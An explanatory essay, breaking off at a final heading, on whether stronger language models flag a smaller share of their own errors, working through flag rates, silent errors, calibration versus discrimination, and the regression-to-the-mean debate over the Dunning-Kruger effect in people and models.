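# Does growing capability worsen a model's awareness of its remaining errors?

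## What it means for a model to recognise its remaining errors

Error recognition is a language model's ability to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then asks it which five answers are wrong. It might mark all five, two of them along with a few correct answers, or none. Those five are the model's remaining errors, the ones it still makes after any checking it does before it replies. Better models make fewer of these errors, but some researchers report that they also recognise a smaller share of them. That could mean self-knowledge gets worse as capability grows, or it could result from how the researchers measured error recognition.

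The difference matters to anyone who relies on a model to mark its own doubtful answers. A person with 100 answers to check will usually review only the doubtful ones. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) likens this to a teacher who rechecks a test only where the pupil hesitated, and so misses confident mistakes. Reading the answers closely may not help much. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) compared 15 user-visible features of a small on-device model's output, including length, hedging words and stated confidence, and found that confident wrong answers looked like confident right ones.

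Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, describes an extreme case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered twelve factual questions with a confidence of 100 on eleven and 95 on the other. The automatic grader marked four answers wrong, one of them only because the model had included a middle initial. A company that sends answers to a human whenever confidence drops below 80 would have sent none of these. The test was tiny, and on a different set of 24 questions the same model's confidence followed its accuracy fairly well.

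### How a model can show doubt

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This number is the model's stated confidence. Researchers with access to the model's internal probabilities don't need to ask. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate, so the probabilities of the tokens in an answer are also a kind of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that these probabilities are the only confidence signal that exists without anyone having to elicit or interpret it. Ordinary users never see them. The word "confidence" refers to both the stated number and the token probabilities.

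Researchers can also show the model its finished answer and ask whether it is correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" as a graded score.

A model can also signal a likely error by refusing to answer, and if it answers anyway, the user doesn't get that warning. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an open-source model was asked for a particular person's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

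These signals agree only partly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and confidence based on token probabilities, and each separately helped to predict when a model would refuse. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on about 7,200 trivia questions. Both kinds of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The researchers then showed the model its answers again and asked it to judge them. Stated confidence partly predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, while token probability did no better than chance. So a finding that stronger models miss more of their errors strictly applies only to the signal the researchers measured.

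### Flag rates, silent errors and the answers left over

A verdict of "incorrect", a refusal, or a confidence below some cut-off can each serve as a flag. The flag rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that it flags. A wrong answer without a flag is a silent error. Models also flag some of their right answers, and the share they flag is the false-alarm rate.

People who discuss whether a model "knows when it is wrong" often confuse the flag rate (the share of wrong answers it flags), the number of silent errors (wrong answers it doesn't flag) per 100 answers, and the share of unflagged answers that are wrong. The last is the error rate for a user who trusts every unflagged answer. Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right, and it accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 24.5 are wrong and Gemma flags about eight of those, a flag rate of 32%. That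 leaves nearly 17 silent errors among roughly 91 unflagged answers, so about 18% of the answers the user trusts are wrong, compared with 24.5% if there were no flags.

In an invented example, two models each answer 100 questions. The weaker one gets 20 wrong and flags 12 of those errors, while the stronger one gets five wrong and flags two. Each also flags about one right answer in twenty (four of 80 and five of 95). The stronger model leaves three errors unflagged, compared with the weaker model's eight, and 3.2% of its unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 9.5%. Yet it flags a smaller share of its errors, 40% rather than 60%, which on its own looks like a loss of self-knowledge. Even if the stronger model flagged nothing, it would leave only five errors unflagged, still fewer than the weaker model does.

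Real models can differ in all three at once. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about a set of synthetic financial documents, three times each, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. If a confidence below 90 counts as a flag, Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged eight of its 13 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol flagged none of its 21, because it put all 123 of its answers at 90 or above. (These counts are for the condition in which the models saw only the relevant documents. Sánchez's grader also marked some right answers wrong when their wording differed from the key, so the error counts probably run high.)

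| Model and type of flag | Wrong per 100 answers | Flag rate | False-alarm rate | Silent errors per 100 answers | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented weaker model | 20 | 60% | 5% | 8 | 9.5% |
| Invented stronger model | 5 | 40% | 5% | 3 | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, verdict | 24.5 | 32% | 2% | 16.7 | 18% |
| Fable 5, confidence below 90 | 10.6 | 62% | 16% | 4.1 | 5.2% |
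| GPT-5.6-sol, confidence below 90 | 17.1 | 0% | 0% | 17.1 | 17.1% |

The number of errors flagged depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 80 instead of 90, Fable 5 flags one of its 13 errors rather than eight, although the model is the same.

A falling flag rate can still come with more silent errors, though. If the invented stronger model had cut its errors only to 15, a flag rate of 40% would have left nine silent errors, one more than before. Something like this happens when a new model simply refuses less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

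Refusals also complicate the counting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a widely used test of factual recall, publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it refused or answered only in part. If refusals and partial answers count as flags, this is one minus the flag rate. Claude Fable 5.2, the top scorer, gets 79% right with a net score (right minus wrong) of 67. That means about 12 wrong answers and nine refusals or partial answers per 100 questions, for a hallucination rate of about 57%. LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by refusing nearly everything, because every refusal lowers the rate, even on a question the model would have got right.

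The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. If the gain is in the net score, Opus 5 must have given more right answers, and also more wrong ones unless Opus 4.8 was already getting about three-quarters of the questions right. The flag rate and the number of silent errors therefore probably both got worse.

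### Misjudging a score and missing an error

Results in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) can be read as showing that stronger models are worse at spotting their own mistakes. Li gave three models 500 multi-step school maths problems, collected the wrong solutions, and asked each model whether its solution was correct. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest model with 94% accuracy, flagged 17 of its 30 errors (57%). GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, flagged 137 of its 168 (82%).

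By the same counts, DeepSeek made 2.6 silent errors per 100 problems and GPT-3.5 made 6.2, so the stronger model did better on that measure. The flag rates are also uncertain. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 75%. The third model, Claude 3 Haiku, doesn't fit the trend, because it was nearly as weak as GPT-3.5 but flagged just 10% of its errors. Li interprets the results to mean that detection depends on a model's architecture. Li reports verdicts only on wrong solutions, so there is no false-alarm rate, and a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%. Li's main result concerns correction, where DeepSeek fixed 17% of its errors and the other two fixed 27% and 29%. Li explains that gap by proposing that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. But fixing an error is a different skill from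 noticing it, and Haiku fixed far more errors than it flagged.

The much better-known Dunning-Kruger effect seems to point the other way. It is the finding from psychology that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic result, in which people in the bottom quarter on a logic test scored at around the 12th percentile but placed themselves, on average, at the 68th. Researchers have long disputed what causes this pattern. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports something similar for six language models on programming questions. Weaker models overestimated their performance, while stronger ones estimated it fairly accurately or underestimated it.

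It is tempting to set these findings against Li's and ask which is right. But the Dunning-Kruger claim is about a total score, and the claim that strong models miss more of their errors is about single answers. Suppose a model estimates its score by counting the answers it didn't flag. Every silent error pushes the estimate up by one and every false alarm pulls it down by one, so

estimated score − true score = silent errors − false alarms.

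A model can estimate its score accurately while recognising none of its errors, because flagging correct answers as wrong can offset missing real errors. A model that gets 95 of 100 answers right, but flags five of those and none of its five errors, will estimate its score at exactly 95. If it instead flags all five errors and ten correct answers, it will estimate 85, which is ten points too low, but a user who reviews the flagged answers will find every error.

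Both claims can be true of the same models. The invented weaker model left 84 answers unflagged and got 80 right, so it overestimated its score by four. The stronger one left 93 unflagged and got 95 right, so it underestimated its score by two. This is a small Dunning-Kruger pattern, even though the stronger model flagged a smaller share of its errors. McIntosh and colleagues similarly point out that a person who reports their score accurately might have good insight or might have made a lucky guess. To measure insight, a researcher has to compare confidence with correctness answer by answer.

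### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence in individual answers has two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right at each confidence level. For example, 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its average level.

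The model with 95 right answers could give all 100 answers a confidence of 95%. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the user find the five errors, since any cut-off would flag either every answer or none. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same example with a fixed confidence of 0.6. A model that gives every right answer 100% and every wrong one 99% has perfect discrimination but is poorly calibrated, because all the answers it rates at 99% are wrong. A few papers, including *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), use "calibration" to mean discrimination.

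Finding errors depends on discrimination, usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Yona and colleagues put typical scores on factual questions between 70% and 85%, but at these levels it is still hard to remove errors without losing many right answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and discrimination of 71%. Lowering the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant losing 52% of the right ones. With discrimination of 85%, the loss was about 28%. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* found a lower score, about 62%, for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

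Developers publish little evidence on whether their models recognise their remaining errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families and found no calibration figures.

A model's calibration figures may improve for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. On the financial documents, GPT-5.6-sol's mean confidence was 98.5 and its accuracy 82.9%, a gap of almost 16 points. On an easy chart-reading quiz that Sánchez also gave it, its mean confidence was 97.9 and its accuracy 97.1%, a gap of less than one point. The gap shrank because the questions were easier, while the model's confidence barely changed.

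## How regression to the mean produces a Dunning-Kruger pattern

Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about what causes the Dunning-Kruger effect. Some attribute it to low scorers' poor self-knowledge. Others think it follows from the arithmetic of comparing scores with self-estimates and would appear even if everyone had equally good insight. The same arithmetic applies to language models, but psychologists have worked it out most fully for people.

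### The 1999 experiments

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested four groups of Cornell undergraduates. One group of 65 rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. Another 45 students took a 20-question logic test, 84 took a 20-question grammar test, and 140 attempted ten puzzles about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Each student then guessed their percentile rank among their peers. Except in the joke study, they also guessed how many questions they had got right.

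The researchers sorted the students into quarters by score and compared each quarter's average percentile with its average guess. The bottom quarter on the joke test scored at the 12th percentile and guessed the 58th. The other tests gave similar results:

| Test | Bottom quarter, actual percentile | Bottom quarter, own guess | Top quarter, actual percentile | Top quarter, own guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
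| Logic | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

On the card puzzles, students in the bottom quarter thought they had solved 5.5 out of ten on average. They had solved 0.3.

Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it, so a lack of skill causes both the error and the failure to notice it. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule, for example, will break it without noticing. Psychologists call this the dual-burden account. Kruger and Dunning thought the top quarter of students judged their own answers well but underestimated their rank because they assumed everyone else had found the test easy too. When students were asked to grade five classmates' grammar tests, the top quarter graded more accurately than the bottom quarter and then raised their estimates of their own rank, while the bottom quarter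 didn't raise theirs.

The last experiment was designed to change people's insight directly. After the card puzzles, half the students received a short lesson in how to solve them. Everyone then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson correctly judged 9.3 of their ten answers, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. The trained students also lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0.

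This is good evidence that knowing how to solve a problem helps a person recognise a wrong solution. It is much weaker evidence on whether weak students recognise a smaller share of their errors than strong ones. The bottom quarter got almost every answer wrong, so judging 3.5 out of ten correctly means they flagged roughly 35% of their errors. Everyone in the top quarter had a perfect score, so they had no errors to find.

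### Deriving the pattern

When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other, which is called regression to the mean. Kruger and Dunning accepted in 1999 that this made some overestimation in the bottom quarter almost inevitable, but they thought the overestimation was too large and too lopsided for regression to explain.

In a simple model of regression to the mean, a test score is a person's true skill plus some luck, such as a few good guesses. The test's reliability, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true skill. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, someone who scores 10 points below the mean is on average only 10 × r points below it in true skill, because part of the low score was bad luck.

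Suppose also that people's estimates of their own score rise by b points for each point of true skill, and that the average estimate is higher than the average score by a fixed amount, the bias. Then, for people with a given score,

average overestimation = bias + (b × r − 1) × (score − mean score).

Overestimation falls as the score rises when b × r is less than 1. For example, if b = 0.5, r = 0.8, the mean score is 50 and the bias is +10, then the average self-estimate is 60. People who score 20 have an average true skill of 26, which is 24 points below the mean. Their self-estimates average 12 points below 60, at 48, so they overestimate themselves by 28 points on average. People who score 80 have an average true skill of 74 and an average self-estimate of 72, so they underestimate themselves by 8 points on average.

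This is a strong Dunning-Kruger pattern, even though everyone in the model has equal insight. Each person's estimate follows the same rule, with the same amount of error.

The errors are lopsided because of the bias. Without it, the two groups would miss by +18 and −18, and adding a general optimism of 10 points changes those errors to +28 and −8. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, make this argument about the joke test, where the average student guessed a rank near the 65th percentile, although the true average is the 50th by definition.

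If people were pessimistic instead, with a bias of −10, the low scorers would overestimate by only 8 points and the high scorers would underestimate by 28. The most skilled people would then appear to lack insight. Katherine Burson and colleagues produced this reversal in 2006 by making a quiz harder, which left people of all abilities pessimistic about their rank. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which Dunning and Kruger co-wrote, objects that the 1999 tests weren't easy, since average scores ran from 49% to 66%. But the model only requires people to be optimistic about their results, as they were on those tests.

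The formula also fits a real exam very closely. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, asked 653 first-year students in the United Arab Emirates to estimate their score on a 20-question course quiz. The average score was 67.8 out of 100 and the average estimate 78.5, a bias of 10.7. From the correlation between the two (0.49) and their spreads, self-estimates rose by about 0.35 points per point of score. That number is the formula's b × r, and putting it in gives the following:

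| Quarter | Average score | Overestimation from the formula | Actual overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 46.9 | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| Second | 64.3 | +13.0 | +12.7 |
| Third | 75.7 | +5.6 | +5.9 |
| Top | 88.8 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

A single straight line for all the students matches each quarter's average to within half a point. The bottom quarter overestimated themselves no more than that line predicts, so the averages alone give no reason to think low scorers followed a different rule.

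The pattern can appear even when people rank themselves correctly. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point out that regression to the mean depends on the slope of the line relating estimates to actual scores, which can be below 1 even when the correlation is perfect. If students' estimates followed the same order as their scores but all fell between 60 and 80, the weakest students would still overestimate themselves the most.

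### Noisy scores and weak self-estimates

In this model, the pattern has two separate causes, and much of the argument since 2002 comes from confusing them. One is luck in the test score (r below 1), and the other is that self-estimates follow skill only weakly (b below 1). The table keeps the mean score at 50 and the bias at +10, and changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Overestimation at a score of 20 | Overestimation at a score of 80 |
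|---|---|---|
| Both causes (b = 0.5, r = 0.8) | +28 | −8 |
| Noisy scores only (b = 1, r = 0.8) | +16 | +4 |
| Weak self-estimates only (b = 0.5, r = 1) | +25 | −5 |
| Both causes, but a second test measures overestimation | +22 | −2 |

The last row shows the usual remedy for noisy scores, which is to sort people into groups by one test and measure their overestimation on another. The original method uses the same score for both steps, which critics call double-dipping. Bad luck on the test then puts a person in the bottom group and also makes their estimate look too high. With a second test, the bad luck doesn't carry over. People who scored 20 on the first test average 26 on the second and still estimate 48, so they overestimate by 22.

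If noisy scores are the only cause, a second test removes the whole pattern, because everyone overestimates by the same 10 points. It can't remove any part of the pattern that comes from weak self-estimates.

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, published the first detailed critique based on regression to the mean. (This Krueger isn't the Kruger of the 1999 study.) They repeated the experiment and found that high and low scorers' errors in rating themselves were no longer asymmetric after statistically removing either regression or people's general tendency to rate themselves above average. They discussed both weak self-estimates and unreliable tests as sources of regression.

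Kruger and Dunning's reply the same year dealt mainly with unreliable tests. They agreed that unreliability contributed to the pattern but argued that it wasn't the full explanation. Ehrlinger and colleagues later corrected for unreliability again in studies of students taking course exams and debaters at tournaments. Dunning wrote in 2011 that the correction made a negligible difference to the bottom group's overestimation. He still defends this view in Conversable Economist's *Interview with David Dunning of Dunning-Kruger Fame* (2024), where he cites nine studies of regression and complains that critics concentrate on the first two experiments of the 1999 paper.

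Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* argues that this reply misses the main objection. Even with a perfectly reliable test, errors in people's guesses would weaken the correlation between scores and self-estimates. In the table, with b = 0.5, raising the reliability from 0.8 to 1 lowers the overestimation at a score of 20 only from 28 to 25. The regression account therefore predicts a negligible correction.

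Replication Index also describes a 2002 simulation in which Phillip Ackerman and colleagues generated two sets of 500 random numbers, correlated at 0.19, and treated one set as scores and the other as self-estimates. The bottom quarter had an average score of −1.22 and an average self-estimate of −0.21. This looks like overestimation, but a lack of insight can't explain the gap because the numbers were randomly generated.

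Dunning's better answer is that calling the pattern regression only relabels it, and psychologists still have to explain why self-estimates follow performance so loosely. This is fair, because a b of 0.5 is a fact about people. But if b is the same for everyone, it is a general human weakness, not the special weakness in the unskilled that the dual-burden account describes.

The distinction also changes what the 1999 training experiment shows. Students lowered their estimates after a lesson, and Kruger and Dunning thought regression couldn't explain this. But a lesson that lets students check their answers makes their estimates follow their scores more closely. In the formula, b rises and the pattern shrinks, whether or not the weak students had less insight than others to begin with.

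Dunning and his critics resumed the argument in 2022 in *The Psychologist*, a British psychology magazine. After an article by McIntosh and Della Sala, Dunning's *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022) cited a study by Feld and colleagues that avoided double-dipping. They asked economics students to estimate their exam results but sorted the students by their grades in earlier courses. The effect became somewhat smaller but survived. McIntosh and Della Sala's *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022) answered that they had never denied the pattern, only the explanation, and that weak self-estimates would produce it even with perfectly precise measurements. The model also gives a moderate reduction, from 28 to 22 in the example.

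The overestimation has consequences whatever its cause. Dunning describes a group of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or lower on an exam had expected a B− on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees that the overestimation is worth knowing about even if it is entirely regression. In *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, he also recommends plotting actual results against predictions instead of the reverse. Grouping people by their predictions shows how well someone who expects 80 actually does, which is more useful in practice.

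### The ends of the scale

A student who scores 3 out of 100 can underestimate their grade by at most three points but can overestimate it by up to 97. Magnus and Peresetsky argue that limits like these explain the whole Dunning-Kruger effect. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their statistics exam grade halfway through the exam, and offered a bonus point to anyone who came within three points. In their model, a student's prediction is the actual grade plus random error, adjusted for each year's average optimism, and must stay between 0 and 100. As a result, low scorers overestimate on average and high scorers underestimate. They report that the model fits the data almost perfectly and conclude that no psychological explanation is necessary.

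The ends of the scale probably matter less than that. In the simplest version of the model, the random error has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so a student who scores 20 would overestimate by only about 0.3 points on average, and one who scores 5 by about 3. Magnus and Peresetsky got their closest fit from a version with softer limits and an error of about 30 points, but the students' actual errors had a standard deviation of only 13. The limits matter more when people estimate percentiles, because those in the bottom quarter are near the 12th percentile on average and have little room to guess lower.

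### Looking for a real difference in insight

Regression produces the pattern by itself, so researchers testing whether unskilled people have less insight need to look for signs that regression doesn't produce. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed two in 2020. If everyone's self-estimates follow the same rule, they should rise with scores along a straight line and scatter around it equally at every level. If low scorers have less insight, the line should start flatter and steepen as scores rise, and the estimates should scatter more at the low end.

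*Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gignac and Zajenkowski found a Dunning-Kruger effect for general intelligence when they used the older method of dividing people into quarters by test score and comparing the groups. But the line relating people's self-estimates to their measured intelligence was essentially straight, and the scatter around it didn't differ significantly across ability levels. Hofer and colleagues then tested 281 people, mostly students, on verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence. The older method showed the effect for verbal, spatial and overall intelligence. Testing the line and the scatter gave some support for the effect only in verbal intelligence, which was also the ability they measured least reliably.

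In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) asked two groups of 425 and 317 people to think of creative uses for objects such as a brick or a car tyre. Judges rated the ideas, and participants rated their own creativity before and after the task, both on its own and compared with other people's. The old method showed a Dunning-Kruger effect in every version, but the new tests didn't consistently support it.

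These newer tests also have weaknesses. Extra scatter among low scorers doesn't show whether they guess too high or too low. The limits of the scale can bend the line or reduce the scatter, and a small difference in insight is hard to detect in a few hundred people. In the UAE quiz, the averages fall on a straight line, but the bottom quarter's estimates had a standard deviation of 11.4 points, compared with 8.3 for the top quarter. The weaker students may have had less insight, or students near 90 may just have had less room to guess high.

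Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) repeated the 1999 logic and grammar tests online with more than 3,500 people each, and compared models of how people judge whether their own answers are right. The best-fitting model assumed that low performers judge their answers less accurately, which Dunning takes as support for the original theory. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that this assumption improved the fit only slightly and made a difference only at the extremes of ability. When Jansen and colleagues plotted their results by quarters, as in the original study, the models with and without the assumption looked the same. The study is probably the best evidence for a real difference in insight between low and high performers, but it also suggests that this difference contributes little to the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

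Dunning cites other evidence that doesn't rely on comparing quarters. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed the test, and only three of them realised it before watching a video of their performance. But the example gives no figure for how many of the students who passed thought they had failed. If nearly everyone assumes they have passed, nearly everyone who fails will be wrong.

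Another of Dunning's examples has a clearer psychological cause. When asked what £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people forget the compounding and confidently answer £200 instead of £265. People with no rule in mind are more likely to realise they don't know. McIntosh and Della Sala agree that a wrong rule can produce real overconfidence, but think such cases are unusual.

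### Confidence in one's own estimate

Coutinho and colleagues also looked for a lack of awareness by asking students, after they had estimated their quiz score, to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were in that estimate. The bottom quarter were less confident than the top quarter (3.2 compared with 3.9), so they seem to have had some sense that their estimates were unreliable. Within the bottom quarter, though, the students whose estimates were furthest off were the most confident in them, while in the top quarter larger errors went with lower confidence. Coutinho and colleagues see this as support for Kruger and Dunning's theory.

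A simpler explanation is that confidence rose with the score students gave themselves, as it did in every quarter. Most of the bottom quarter overestimated themselves, so a higher estimate usually meant a larger error. In the top quarter, where underestimation was more common, a higher estimate often meant a smaller error. The link between confidence and error could therefore change direction even if all the students were equally aware of their mistakes. Self-estimates explained 12% of the variation in confidence in the bottom quarter and 44% in the top quarter, while the size of the error explained 6% and 11%. To rule this explanation out, researchers would need to compare students who gave the same estimate but got different scores.

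### Measuring insight answer by answer

McIntosh and colleagues ran the most direct test of the dual-burden account, specifying their design and main analysis in advance. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles that showed a grid of shapes with one piece missing and two options for filling it. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On the next 90, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their score and rank. Using separate puzzles to measure skill and overestimation avoided counting the same lucky or unlucky answers in both measures.

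The Dunning-Kruger pattern still appeared. Skill correlated at −0.57 with overestimation of rank and at −0.43 with overestimation of score. Participants were optimistic about their rank, guessing the 58th percentile on average, and low performers made the larger errors. They were pessimistic about their score, guessing 62 on average when the true average was 78 (on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect). For score, high performers made the larger errors, underestimating themselves by more than low performers overestimated themselves. As in the model, a change in general optimism is enough to produce this reversal.

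The confidence ratings measured insight separately. Less skilled participants were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning's theory predicts. But people who barely understand a puzzle also have little information for judging their answer. When the researchers allowed for this by dividing each person's ability to judge answers by their ability to solve the puzzles, the difference disappeared. The ratio's correlation with puzzle performance was only −0.13, which isn't clearly different from zero.

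McIntosh and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to the overestimation of rank. The path through puzzle performance had a strength of −0.69, while the measures of insight together had a weak effect in the opposite direction, at +0.15. Part of the performance effect is built in, because overestimation is the self-estimate minus performance. The result still counts against the dual-burden account, which predicts that poor insight should add to the pattern.

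An earlier experiment, which McIntosh and Della Sala describe, is more convincing because the researchers changed performance directly. They asked people to point at dots that flashed on a touchscreen. Less accurate people overestimated their success more and were worse at judging individual attempts. The researchers then gave inaccurate people bigger dots and accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half of them. The inaccurate people were still worse at judging individual attempts, but they no longer overestimated themselves more than the others did, so their poorer insight had not caused the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

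The puzzle experiment also gives a human comparison for the claim that stronger language models miss more of their own errors. When participants got a puzzle wrong, their average confidence was a little below the middle of the scale, and it was about the same at every skill level. Better performers differed mainly in being much more confident when they were right.

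## Dunning-Kruger and hard-easy patterns in language models

*The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (Singh, Devkota and colleagues, 2023) was an early search for the Dunning-Kruger effect in language models. The researchers gave nine models 40 questions on popular myths, maths and law-school logic puzzles, and asked for a confidence from 1 to 10 before and after each answer. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with 25 right, but its confidence was above 7 on all 40 questions, so its ratings didn't reveal its 15 errors. Claude 2 was less accurate, but after answering it rated 14 of its answers below 5, and all 14 were wrong. The test was small, and the researchers used more elaborate prompts for some models than for others. They saw parallels with the Dunning-Kruger effect but no solid evidence of it.

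### The code-model study

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* describes a much larger test. Its researchers gave six models about 29,300 multiple-choice questions on 37 programming languages, and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. For each model and language they calculated

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right.

The reported Dunning-Kruger pattern takes two forms. Across models, weak ones such as Mistral 7B and Phi-3 overestimated their performance the most. Within a single model, overconfidence was highest in the programming languages where the model performed worst, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon.

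Both comparisons relate overconfidence to accuracy, but overconfidence is itself defined as confidence minus accuracy. As in the regression formula for people, overconfidence therefore falls as accuracy rises unless confidence rises by at least as much.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, works out the general condition for human judges. Overconfidence falls as accuracy rises whenever

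(correlation between confidence and accuracy) × (spread of confidence) < (spread of accuracy).

Average confidence usually varies less from test to test than accuracy does, so nearly every judge meets this condition. Merkle's example of a useless judge is a student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. The student's confidence is unrelated to the questions, so the correlation is zero and the pattern always appears.

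Some language models come close to this case. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, generated 10,000 reasoning questions from facts in Wikidata and put them to five models:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
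| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |

A straight line fitted to overconfidence against accuracy for these five models has a slope of about −1, because confidence barely differs between the weakest model and the strongest. GPT-3.5 and o1 both report about 95% confidence whatever their accuracy, and o1 is right more often, so the table gives no evidence that the two models set their confidence differently. GPT-3.5's overconfidence is still a problem for anyone relying on its answers.

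Sun and colleagues also compared confidence with correctness within each model. When confidence dropped from 100% to 90%, accuracy fell by about 26 points for GPT-4o, 28 for o1 and 14 for GPT-3.5. They call this a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect in the more advanced models, because overconfidence grows faster as confidence falls. But a steep drop helps users look for errors, because an answer given with slightly lower confidence is then much more likely to be wrong.

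The steepness of the drop doesn't measure insight either. Llama 3.1 8B's drop was little more than half as steep as GPT-4o's, yet its confidence explained about as much of the variation in correctness (8%, compared with 7% for GPT-4o) because it used a wider range of confidence levels. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes the same result as an "inverted" Dunning-Kruger pattern, so the term is too loose to be much help here.

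### Problems in the code study's statistics

The code study's correlations don't test its main claim, that overconfidence is higher for weaker models and languages. That claim predicts a negative correlation between accuracy and overconfidence. The tables instead correlate accuracy with the difference between "absolute" and "relative" confidence, which doesn't measure overconfidence because it is calculated without accuracy. The correlation is also positive, at 0.775, and the paper interprets it as showing that overestimation is higher for better models and languages, the reverse of its abstract.

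Absolute confidence is the number a model gives with its answer. To measure relative confidence, the researchers showed a model pairs of questions and asked which it was more confident of answering. They turned these choices into ratings, much as chess players earn ratings from their games, and rescaled them so that the lowest-rated question got 0 and the highest got 1. A model that was sure of every answer and a model that doubted every answer would both have ratings from 0 to 1. The average rating therefore doesn't measure how many questions a model expects to get right, and subtracting accuracy from it has no clear meaning. The average also tends to fall in the middle of the scale for any model, which makes weak models look overconfident and strong ones underconfident. The paper reports this crossover as a sign that strong models may underestimate themselves.

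The table also has identical rows for the comparison across languages and the comparison across models, including a p-value of about 2 in 100 million. That p-value is right for a rank correlation of 0.775 among 37 languages but impossible for six models, which can be ranked in only 720 ways, so even a perfect match would have a p-value of about 0.003. The row for models is probably a copying error. The same three coefficients also appear as the baseline for a later experiment on a different dataset with only eight languages. The main remaining evidence for the headline claim is therefore the graphs of average confidence and accuracy, which have the built-in slope.

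In another variation, the researchers sampled answers repeatedly from the same model and treated each set of answers as a separate participant. They report the strongest effect here. But these "participants" all have the same skill, so their scores differ only by luck, and low skill can't explain why some overestimate themselves more than others. If the effect really is strongest in this case, that favours a statistical cause. The paper leaves open whether the effect has a cognitive cause that models share with people, has a cognitive cause specific to models, or is purely statistical.

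### When luck in the score matters

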